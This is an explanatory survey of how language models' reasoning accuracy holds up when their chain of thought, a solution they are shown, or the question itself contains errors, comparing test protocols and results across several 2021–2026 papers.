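# Recoverability, diagnosability and reliability as separate tests of reasoning robustness in language models

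## Why a model that can solve a problem may fail when its context contains an error

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text, before it gives a final answer. Evaluations usually give the model a plain question and check its answer. In real use, the model's context is often messier and may include another model's unfinished reasoning, a faulty draft, or a question full of typos. Three tests measure how well a model copes with such material. Recoverability concerns errors in the model's own chain of thought, diagnosability concerns errors in a solution shown to the model, and reliability concerns disturbances in the question.

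Scores on these tests can fall far below scores on plain questions. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. It answered 84.9% of a set of grade-school word problems correctly. On problems it had solved in all four attempts, it reached the right answer only 14.7% of the time when its chain of thought contained a misleading passage. Other testers have measured far higher recovery rates for the same model using another kind of corruption, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up.

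### How an error becomes evidence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in the question and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and the cycle starts again. For a question $q$ and a chain of thought $c_1, \dots, c_T$, the probability of the whole chain is

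$$P(c_1,\dots,c_T \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(c_t \mid q, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

The formula conditions on the question, a correct step and a wrong step in the same way, with no term that marks any of them as doubtful. If a model gives a wrong step little weight, it learned to do so in training.

In a simple school problem, Maya buys 5 packs of 12 pens, gives away 18 and shares the rest equally among 6 pupils, and the question is how many pens each pupil gets. There are 60 pens, 42 remain, and each pupil gets 7. If the chain of thought already contains the line "5 × 12 = 72", the next line is very likely to be "72 − 18 = 54", because in nearly all written arithmetic a line that follows "= 72" continues with 72. Dividing 54 by 6 then gives 9. The question still mentions 5 packs of 12, and a model that multiplies again will get 60, but the next line normally builds on the more recent evidence,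 which is the 72. The wrong answer is also a whole number, so it looks plausible. If the error had been 70 instead, each pupil would have got 8⅔ pens, and the fraction might have prompted a check.

In 2021, models' inability to recover from their own errors looked close to a fixed limit. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K set of 8,500 grade-school problems, said models that generate text one token at a time "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". That is too strong for current reasoning models, which often write "wait" and go back. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) conjectured that models lack practice at correcting errors, because training text may contain few or no examples of an error followed immediately by its correction.

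*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that mistakes in a model's context lead to further mistakes. In each turn of its test, the model was given a word and had to look up the word's value and add it to a running total. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and increasing model size did not fix this. Sinha and colleagues give the same explanation as above, that a model that has learned to produce the most likely next token assigns a higher probability to another mistake when its context is full of them.

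In the same experiment, Qwen3 models with thinking mode on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the text. Or the models may have avoided the effect because the set-up deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so their reasoning starts afresh each turn. If the second reason is correct, the result gives little reason to expect good recoverability, which concerns errors in the chain of thought that the model is still writing.

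Reasoning models do worse when they have to work with faulty text. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 of them one or two wrong draft solutions, told them to verify each draft, and asked for a new solution. For most of the open-weight models, accuracy on competition mathematics dropped by around 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect varied widely between models. On ten problems from the AIME 2024 contest, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.75%. Labelling the draft as incorrect did not remove the drop. In a number puzzle whose solutions have a tree structure, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without a draft were. However, Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models sometimes get wrong, so some of these failures may partly reflect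 the difficulty of the problems.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) rules out another explanation, that the models would have made the same mistakes anyway. The testers planted random wrong options from a multiple-choice science test in the models' context. Across seven models, more than 75% of the wrong selections repeated a mistake already in the context. A model choosing at random among three wrong options would match a single planted one about a third of the time. The models also became more confident after answers appeared in the context, including incorrect ones.

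### What outcome-only training rewards

Outcome-only training, also called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards a model based only on its final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a well-known case. For the model R1-Zero the company drew 16 attempts at each question from the model itself. Simple rules then scored each attempt for a correct answer, with a second reward for keeping to the required format. The training algorithm compares attempts within the group, giving attempt $i$ the advantage

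$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 12 of 16 attempts at the pens problem end in the correct answer, 7, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable.

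When training rewards only the final answer, the intermediate steps are not scored. A chain of reasoning that contains the errors "5 × 12 = 72" and "72 − 18 = 42" but still reaches the correct answer, 7, receives the same reward as a flawless one. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes more generally that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that a verifier can follow the written reasoning to the answer, or that the model's answer depends on that reasoning.

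Outcome-only training works very well for its purpose. It raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, and during training the model began to write "wait" and re-examine its steps without being taught to. But it learned to do this on clean questions, with reasoning it had written entirely itself. Li and colleagues argue that such training does not explicitly teach a model when to distrust its context, and that any self-checking that emerges is a by-product.

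Outcome-only training can teach some recovery, because a model's own attempts contain mistakes and an attempt that recovers from one still earns the reward. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised recoverability in two small models, and suggests this exposure to failed attempts as the reason. But the model mainly practises on the errors it tends to make, which are rare on easy problems. If all 16 attempts at the pens problem succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes no learning signal from correctness. A tester can still insert "5 × 12 = 72" into the model's context after training. GASP, the training method that Li and colleagues (a different Li) propose, deliberately includes corrupted reasoning in training.

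### One problem, three tests

The pens problem can be used for all three tests, which differ in what part of the context the tester corrupts and what the model must produce.

| Test | Corrupted part | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | The model's own chain of thought | The plain question, and a chain of thought that already says "5 × 12 = 72" | The final answer is 7 |
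| Diagnosability | A finished solution in the prompt | The plain question, and "Step 1: 5 × 12 = 72. Step 2: 72 − 18 = 54. Step 3: 54 ÷ 6 = 9" | The model names step 1 as the first wrong step |
| Reliability | The question | "Maya buys 5 pakcs of 12 pens at $4 a pack, gives away 18 and shaers the rest equally among 6 pupils. How many pens does each pupil get?" | The final answer is 7 |

In a recoverability test, the part of the chain of thought already in place is the prefix, and what the model writes after it, up to and including the answer, is the continuation. A corrupted prefix is one into which the tester has put a wrong step, an irrelevant passage or noise. In Li and Goyal's notation, a model $M$ produces

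$$(r_{\text{off}}, a_{\text{off}}) \sim M(\cdot \mid q, [r_{\text{og}}, r_{\text{steer}}])$$

where $r_{\text{og}}$ is reasoning that the model wrote earlier, $r_{\text{steer}}$ is the inserted passage, and $r_{\text{off}}$ and $a_{\text{off}}$ are the new reasoning and answer. Recoverability is the share of cases in which $a_{\text{off}}$ is correct. The inserted text goes into the region reserved for the model's own thinking, so the format does not mark it as foreign. Only the answer counts. A model that writes "wait, that should be 60" and a model that silently carries on with 60 get the same score.

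Diagnosability tests whether a model can find the error in a solution it is given. In the table, steps 2 and 3 do correct arithmetic on a wrong number from step 1, so a model gets no credit for pointing to step 3 because the answer there should have been 7. Stricter versions of the test also require the model to explain the error correctly, in this case by saying that five twelves make 60. The score is the share of solutions for which the model meets the requirement.

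In the reliability test, the model writes all of its own reasoning, and only the wording of the question is changed. This change, called a perturbation, must not alter the correct answer. For example, the question may mention a price of $4 that isn't needed to solve the problem, and the model may multiply by it anyway. Reliability is the share of perturbed questions that the model answers correctly, which is narrower than the everyday sense of giving the same result every time.

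A model may fail to correct an error in its own output even when it can correct the same error from an outside source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared the two cases and found that most of the models it tested corrected the outside error more often, a gap it calls the self-correction blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the average blind-spot rate as 64.5% across fourteen open models and reports that appending the word "Wait" cuts it by 89.3%, which suggests that the models have the ability to correct these errors but don't use it. The same "5 × 12 = 72" could therefore cause more trouble in a model's own reasoning than in a solution it is asked to mark.

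### Clean accuracy and the clean-solved subset

A model that gives a wrong answer after a corrupted prefix may have failed because of the prefix or because it is poor at such problems anyway. Testers therefore need a baseline called clean accuracy, which is the share of problems the model answers correctly when the question is unaltered and the model writes all the reasoning itself.

A baseline for the whole set doesn't show which individual failures the corruption caused, so testers usually also discard the problems that a model cannot reliably solve. The clean-solved subset consists of the problems that a model answers correctly in every one of several clean attempts. Li and colleagues require four correct answers out of four, and report all three tests mainly on the problems that pass. Li and Goyal use a stricter rule for one comparison, keeping only questions that each of their 15 models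 solved eight times out of eight. A model therefore starts from about 100% on such a subset, and a score of 60% after corruption can be read as a loss of about 40 points.

The filter can let through problems that the model sometimes fails. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten will solve it four times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and could then fail a fifth attempt even without any corruption. Selecting solved problems also introduces a bias, which matters when comparing the three scores.

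### Where the three names come from

The tests were in use before they had a shared vocabulary. Diagnosability goes back to benchmarks in which a model must find the first error in a solution. One of these, *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is built on the GSM8K problems and calls the task "meta-reasoning", or reasoning about reasoning. Reliability comes from perturbation benchmarks. *RUPBench* (Wang and Zhao, 2024) applied nine kinds of change, including typing errors, reworded sentences and distracting details, to 15 reasoning datasets and used the term "robustness".

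Recoverability, the only one of the three tests to keep its original name, appeared in October 2025 in the first version of Li and Goyal's paper *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2026. Li and Goyal paired it with guidability, a test of whether a model can build on correct partial reasoning from a stronger one. In February 2026, the GASP paper by Li and colleagues left out guidability and grouped recoverability with two older tests, which it renamed "diagnosability" and "reliability". It treated failures on all three as signs of a single deficiency in how models handle an unreliable context.

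## Recoverability: reaching the right answer from a corrupted chain of thought

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal ran their recoverability test on 15 models with public weights.

### The protocol

The tester first gives the model $M$ a question $q$ with a known answer $a^*$ and lets it work undisturbed. If the model gets it wrong, the tester drops the question. If the model gets it right, the tester keeps its chain of thought $r$ and does the following:

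1. Cut $r$ after a fraction $p$ of its length, at the end of the nearest sentence. What remains is $r_{\text{og}}$. Li and Goyal use five values of $p$: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
2. Give the same model a different question $q'$ and keep the first 20% of the chain of thought that it writes. This is the inserted passage, $r_{\text{steer}}$.
3. Join the two pieces with a line break and the words "Wait. Let me think", and place the result in the region reserved for the model's own thinking.
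4. Let the model continue, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, until it gives an answer $a_{\text{off}}$.
5. Compare $a_{\text{off}}$ with $a^*$. A program does this for mathematics, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rechecks the answers that the program marks as wrong.

With $N$ questions and five cut positions, the score is

$$\text{Recoverability}(M) = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a_{\text{off}}^{(i,p)} = a_i^*\right]$$

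where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A continuation that never reaches an answer counts as wrong, so a model that finds its way back to the question but runs out of tokens has failed.

The paper illustrates the test with the equation $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, whose solution is 5. Partway through the algebra, the chain of thought switches to calculating the age of the oldest sample that carbon-14 can date. A model that recovers returns to the equation instead of giving an age in years.

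The inserted passage contains no false statements about the equation and may even be sound reasoning about carbon dating. This protocol therefore tests whether a model detects that it has drifted onto another problem, which is different from detecting an arithmetic error such as 5 × 12 = 72. Recovery rates can differ greatly between kinds of corruption. Qwen3-8B recovers 85.9% of the time here, compared with 14.7% in the GASP paper.

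Li and Goyal had practical reasons for using a different question. A model that just finishes the inserted passage will answer the wrong question, so nobody has to judge whether the passage is misleading enough. The method also needs only one extra run per question, and the tester doesn't have to guess which other model might supply the text in real use. A model might be unusually bad at rejecting its own prose, so Li and Goyal also tested passages from five other models, chosen at random. Fourteen of the 15 scores moved by less than five points, some up and some down, and the remaining one rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

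The joining phrase, "Wait. Let me think", may matter more. It imitates the way reasoning models break off to correct themselves. In a model's own writing, the text after such a phrase is usually more reliable than the text before it, but here the phrase introduces a digression.

### Results on 15 open-weight models

The models range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. To compare them on equal terms, Li and Goyal picked 200 mathematics questions easy enough that all 15 models had solved them in all eight attempts. With the passage inserted, average accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9%. On programming questions, where they tested 14 of the models, average accuracy fell to 59.1%.

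The averages hide a very wide spread. In this selection, the benchmark column gives each model's average on five standard mathematics tests.

| Model | Benchmark average, mathematics (%) | Recoverability, mathematics (%) | Recoverability, code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
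| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 46.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 40.7 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 43.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | not tested |

AM-Thinking-32B has the best benchmark average of the 15 models, but when its chain of thought is corrupted, it fails two-thirds of the questions that it otherwise always solves. Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a twentieth as many parameters, fails almost none. Larger models don't necessarily recover better within the same family either, as Qwen3-32B does much worse than Qwen3-1.7B.

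Li and Goyal also gave each model its own set of 200 questions, including some that it had solved only once in eight attempts. Average recoverability on these sets was about 54%. The lower figure partly reflects difficulty, because a model that gets back to the question still has to solve it. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 40.9% of the time on questions it had solved once in eight attempts and 91.3% of the time on those it had solved every time. LIMO-32B, however, recovered about 15% of the time on both kinds of question, so difficulty explains little of its failure.

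A longer digression did little additional harm to most models. Li and Goyal doubled the passage to 40% of the other chain of thought, again on each model's own questions. Over the four cut positions common to both runs, nine of the 15 models changed by less than four points. The largest losses, of 10 to 14 points, were in three of the smaller models: R1-Qwen-1.5B, R1-Qwen-7B and DeepMath-1.5B.

### Why an interruption at the start does most harm

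All 15 models did worst when the passage came at the beginning, before any of their own reasoning. R1-Qwen-32B recovered 21.0% of the time at that position and 70.5% of the time when a fifth of its own reasoning came first.

Reasoning models usually open by restating the question and do little to solve it there. Li and Goyal hypothesize that this restatement anchors the reasoning that follows. With a cut at 0%, the chain of thought starts with the inserted passage, so the real question appears only in the prompt. The inserted passage is itself the opening of a chain of thought about another question, so it will usually restate that question instead.

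To test the hypothesis, they repeated the experiment but kept the first paragraph of the model's original reasoning. The results below are the published rates averaged over the 15 models.

| Position of the inserted passage | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test (%) | 55.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| First paragraph kept (%) | 84.5 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 78.7 |

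At 0%, all 15 models improved, and R1-Qwen-32B went from 21.0% to 74.5%. The paragraph adds no information to the prompt, so this is good evidence that the opening matters. It is weaker evidence that the restatement caused the improvement, because the change also gives the model some text of its own before the interruption. Testing a paragraph of the model's own writing that left out the question would have separated the two explanations.

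Recovery also changed at the later positions, where keeping the first paragraph should make almost no difference because a chain of thought cut at 20% or beyond should already contain it. Recovery rose by several points on average at 20%, 40% and 60%. At 80%, it fell for 11 of the 15 models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B (from 95.5% to 66.0%), Qwen3-1.7B (from 98.0% to 82.0%) and Qwen3-32B (from 82.5% to 67.5%). Chance variation over 200 questions would rarely produce drops that large, so something else probably differed between the two runs, but the paper doesn't identify it.

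The paper's text also overstates how consistent the result is. It reports an average above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, but its own figures put QwQ-32B at 79.0%, slightly below that model's score in the standard test. The comparison at 0% is more reliable.

### Guidability and self-revision

Guidability, the companion test from Li and Goyal, reverses the set-up by starting the model's chain of thought with correct but unfinished reasoning from a stronger model. It tests whether the model can then answer a question that it solves at most once in eight attempts on its own. The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, and the model received the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of it. Li and Goyal left out the five best models because too few questions met this threshold for them.

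None of the remaining ten models got more than 9.2% right on mathematics questions that were hard for all of them. On questions chosen separately for each model, the average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the inserted passages already contained the answer. R1-Qwen-1.5B got some questions wrong even when the passage contained the answer. When it received 80% of the helper's reasoning, 46.2% of the passages contained the answer, but it got only 43.0% of the questions right.

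Guidability on programming questions was higher, at 36% to 56% on each model's own set. To check how much the models' own reasoning contributed, Li and Goyal closed the thinking section right after the helper's passage, which forced an immediate answer. With 80% of the passage in place, R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 66.0% this way and 60.8% when it could keep reasoning.

Models have difficulty using the opening of a stronger model's reasoning to solve questions they couldn't already solve. Unfamiliar text is not in itself the obstacle, since accuracy stayed at 98% or above when models were given such openings on questions they always solve.

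A model could score almost perfectly on recoverability by discarding its entire chain of thought and starting again, but it would then fail at guidability. Qwen3-1.7B's scores of 98.4% on recoverability and 6.1% on guidability are consistent with this behavior, but they don't establish it, because all ten models score very low on guidability.

Self-revision is another related ability, in which a model is told to revise its own finished but wrong solution. In a recoverability test, the chain of thought is unfinished, the model gets no warning that part of it is corrupted, and the model has already shown that it can solve the question.

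Self-revision does not always give good results, even with the warning. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer a question and then repeatedly write a new solution with its previous one in view. Accuracy declined over the rounds. When the model instead made independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts. Because the previous solution could be right or wrong, the experiment measures revision as a whole, not just error correction.

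### Errors that build up over a long task

In a long task, a model supplies the errors itself. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for how far it gets. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it recovers from a share $\rho$ of its errors, its chance of getting through a step intact rises from $p$, its accuracy per step, to $p + (1-p)\rho$. With $\rho$ at 75%, it has an even chance of completing 277 steps, the same as if its accuracy had risen to 99.75% without recovery.

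This calculation treats errors as independent, but in the lookup-and-add experiment earlier errors made later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in three more realistic settings: household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), questions for a general assistant (GAIA) and simulated online shopping (WebShop). Telling models without a thinking mode to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect. Deleting the earlier history reduced it, but this avoids the need to recover.

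How much the model has to carry forward also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same range of Qwen3 models on a simpler task, writing down a counter and adding 1 at each step. The models kept the counter correct where Sinha and colleagues' running sum goes wrong. But injecting blocks of text into the context harmed the counter far more than the work within each step.

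A model's accuracy on a problem may also be a poor guide to its accuracy once the conversation contains errors. *Pigeonholing* compares models' accuracy over 50 attempts at each problem, with and without two earlier errors in the conversation. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On science questions, the correlation for the small model Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.30 after two errors to about zero after ten. After earlier errors, some models therefore fail on problems they otherwise solve reliably about as readily as on problems they find hard.

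### Agents that inherit a failed attempt

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a computer terminal, and sees the results. Its past errors can remain in altered files and settings as well as in text. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents, adapts the recoverability test to agents. Letta had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a terminal. It then gave each failed attempt to a stronger model, which had to complete the task from there.

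The five models tested averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% when they started from a failed attempt. The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet led the ordinary benchmark with 34.8% but came third on Recovery-Bench, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the ordinary benchmark but came first on Recovery-Bench. *Recovery-Bench* concludes in its conference abstract that resilience to a polluted context is a distinct measure of an agent. Five models, all from 2025, are a small sample for that conclusion.

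The fall from 26.3% to 11.2% is also not directly comparable with Li and Goyal's results. Li and Goyal tested models on questions the models always solved. Letta did not, so many failures on Recovery-Bench would have happened anyway. Letta also selected tasks that gpt-4o-mini had failed, which probably made the set somewhat harder than Terminal-Bench as a whole.

Letta then varied what the new agent received. The altered files and settings alone significantly lowered the models' performance. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered it further, and adding the full list of actions lowered it most, even though a record of what went wrong should help an agent undo it.

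Some of the loss may come from resuming a task partway through, whether or not the earlier work contained mistakes. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested this by interrupting agents at set points and having them resume the same task. Across GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three benchmarks, average success dropped from 41.7% to 28.0%, although the earlier work had not been selected for failure. It also compared a structured summary with a summary plus the full action history. The summary alone did better in 11 of 18 settings, only slightly more than half, so this is weak support at best for Letta's finding about full histories.

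Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through its screens and menus, face a similar problem when they click into the wrong state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) defines recovery by the state the agent restores rather than by a final answer. An agent has recovered if the same later actions would have the same results from that state as from the one it was supposed to restore. For example, an agent that has changed the wrong setting must put it back so that the rest of the task runs as it would have without the mistake.

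By this standard, the agents had neither the tendency nor the ability to recover on their own. Accurate recovery by a model closed much of the gap and raised success on whole tasks. Typical failures were seeing things on the screen that were not there and losing track of the current state. *Lost in Recovery* also warns that a weak agent's attempt at recovery can take the task further off course. Instructing a model to recover only draws out abilities it already has.

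### Which models outsiders can test

Recovery-Bench could include closed models because an agent's past actions reach the model as ordinary messages. But in Li and Goyal's test, the tester has to write into the chain of thought itself. Anyone can do that with a model whose weights are public, by running it themselves and composing the whole text it continues from. All 15 models that Li and Goyal tested have public weights, and they are small by current standards.

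The main closed providers did not let testers edit a model's reasoning in 2026. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted blocks, so a tester can't cut it at a chosen sentence or splice in a passage. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction introduced that year. The API now checks that each block is sent back with the same conversation before it, and returns an error if anything has changed, unless the developer chooses to have the block dropped. The check applies to all API accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for several slightly older models.

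Anthropic says the restriction is meant to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's output without permission. A user could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before an encrypted block. The same restriction also affects robustness testers who edit the context for harmless reasons.

An older workaround was prefill, in which a developer supplies the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from them. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards no longer support it either, according to a release note from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Prefill was an imperfect substitute anyway, because it lets a tester corrupt only the visible reply, not the reasoning before it.

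Google attaches "thought signatures" to Gemini's replies. These signatures preserve the state of the model's reasoning in a form that developers can't read. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* warns that a shortened or damaged signature causes an error. If a developer edits earlier turns, the service leaves the mismatched thoughts out of the model's context. OpenAI's API also passes reasoning back in encrypted form, according to OpenAI's *Input Items*.

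Unlike most companies that offer their models online, DeepSeek lets developers supply the chain of thought for the model's latest message and have the model continue from it, using a trial feature of its *Chat Completions API*. Testers can therefore run the protocol on DeepSeek's hosted models without needing hardware that can run them.

For the closed models, outsiders have to plant the error outside the chain of thought, such as in the prompt, an earlier turn or an action history. Such tests may make a model look more robust than it is, since most models correct an error from an outside source more readily than the same error in their own output.

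## Why measured recovery rates differ so widely

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* and the GASP paper by Li and colleagues both report recoverability scores for three of the same small models. For each model, the two papers' scores differ by 48 to 71 points.

| Model | Li and Goyal (%) | GASP paper, before training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 60.6 | 12.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 82.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.9 | 14.7 |

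Both papers used problems that the models reliably solve without interference, so a lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain the gap. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found even higher rates, with near-perfect recovery in most of the nine open-weight models they tested. R1-Qwen-1.5B was the weakest of the nine, and it still gave the right answer about 88% of the time after a wrong step. The measured recovery rate for this same model therefore varies from about one in eight to seven in eight, depending on the paper.

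### Seven interventions on the same chains of thought

Von Recum and colleagues collected 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science questions and 326 logic puzzles that all nine models had answered correctly. They cut each model's own chain of thought at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, always at the end of a step. At each cut they made seven altered versions, and the model wrote eight continuations of each, for a total of 280 continuations per problem for every model. Their main score counts a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer.

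Recovery can also take extra reasoning. The last column gives the median of the nine models' reported increases in chain-of-thought length, not counting the inserted text.

| Intervention | What happens at the cut | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Another model adds one correct step | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Another model rewords everything up to the cut | −37% |
| Random characters | Stray characters fill a third of the last step | +18% |
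| Unrelated text | A Wikipedia paragraph replaces the last step | +158% |
| Wrong step | Another model adds a plausible but wrong step | +16% |
| False fact | Another model adds an invented mathematical statement | +20% |
| Unrelated opening | One sentence that starts reasoning about another topic replaces the last step | +35% |

The median is a better guide than the average here because Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so its extra length probably has little to do with recovering from errors. The Wikipedia paragraph made R1-Qwen-1.5B's reasoning more than seven times as long.

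Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to be harmless. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the rewording's tendency to remove expressions of doubt. But the comparison with the other interventions is uneven, because the paraphrase replaces the whole chain of thought up to the cut, while the others change only the last step. And when GPT-5.1 compared 100 of the mathematics paraphrases with their originals, it rated 7 as not equivalent, so lost content may account for part of the drop.

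The strongest models also withstood repeated errors. On the logic puzzles, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B both went from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. R1-Qwen-7B fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and R1-Qwen-1.5B from 63.4% to 45.6%.

### Protocols side by side

The three recoverability tests differ in nearly every choice a tester has to make.

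| Choice | Li and Goyal | GASP paper | Von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | The model's reasoning about another question | The model's own next lines, edited to contain an error | Seven kinds |
| Length of insertion | 20% of the other chain of thought | About 10% of the original one | One step or paragraph, except for paraphrases |
| Cut positions | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80% | 0, 25, 50, 75% | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% |
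| Problems | Five mathematics benchmarks | GSM8K | Competition mathematics, science, logic |
| Filter | All 15 models correct, 8 times out of 8 | Tested model correct, 4 times out of 4 | All nine models correct |
| Token limit | 32,000 | Not stated for the evaluation | Not stated |
| Score | Average | Average | Majority of eight, with averages in an appendix |

No experiment has changed these choices one at a time between the protocols, but each paper varies some of them within its own experiments, which rules out several explanations.

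### An off-topic passage or a false equation

The first two columns differ most obviously in the kind of corruption. The GASP paper replaces the next stretch of correct reasoning with a lightly edited copy, rather than switching the model to another question. The prompt in its appendix requires the corrupting model to change existing numbers where there are any, keep the style and number of sentences, and leave at least one false equation. In the pens problem, "5 × 12 = 60" would become "5 × 12 = 72" with every other word unchanged. GPT-5 wrote the corruptions for the evaluation, although the paper doesn't specify whether it received this prompt.

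The results from von Recum and colleagues don't support the plausible idea that a small error in familiar wording is generally harder to notice than a sudden change of subject. These results are average success rates on mathematics over their five cut positions.

| Model | Correct step (%) | Wrong step (%) | Unrelated opening (%) | Wikipedia paragraph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.5 | 67.6 | 94.4 |
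| QwQ-32B | 98.9 | 99.1 | 90.9 | 81.0 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 90.7 | 87.6 | 84.7 | 77.9 |

Recovery depends on the kind of corruption. EXAONE-Deep-32B almost always recovers from a wrong step, but with an unrelated opening at the 10% cut it succeeds only 48.7% of the time. The most harmful corruption also differs by model. It is the unrelated opening for EXAONE-Deep-32B and the Wikipedia paragraph for QwQ-32B. But for all three models, the wrong step does less harm than either kind of off-topic text, the reverse of what the gap between the first two papers would suggest.

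These wrong steps may have been too easy, and some may not have been wrong at all. The paper illustrates them with a problem in which putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. In the supposedly wrong step, the new number equals 500 plus the original and is also 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true, since the original number is 64 and 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. Von Recum and colleagues report checks on the paraphrases but none on whether the wrong steps contain errors, so their recovery rates for this intervention could be too high by an unknown amount.

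### False equations in short solutions

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, used corruptions closer to the GASP corruption. They gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem, once correct and once corrupted, and had them finish it. They used 100 problems for each of five corruptions and defined robustness as accuracy after the corrupted steps divided by accuracy after the correct ones. The last column shows how much robustness rises with a tenfold increase in parameters, according to a fitted line.

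| Corruption | Example | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Gain in robustness per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 9 × 4 = 15 | 18.0 | 0.194 |
| Changed unit | 160 minutes becomes 9,600 seconds | 8.6 | 0.065 |
| False authority | "The problem author thinks" and a false equation, after the correct one | 2.8 | 0.026 |
| Skipped steps | The solution jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 2.2 | 0.031 |
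| Extra steps | Irrelevant remarks between correct steps | 0.4 | 0.006 |

For arithmetic errors, the line rises from a robustness of about 0.61 at 10 billion parameters to 0.80 at 100 billion. For extra steps it is almost flat, because even small models ignore the irrelevant remarks. This helps explain why Li and Goyal, who tested only digressions, saw no consistent benefit from size. Size seems to help most when the model has to redo a calculation.

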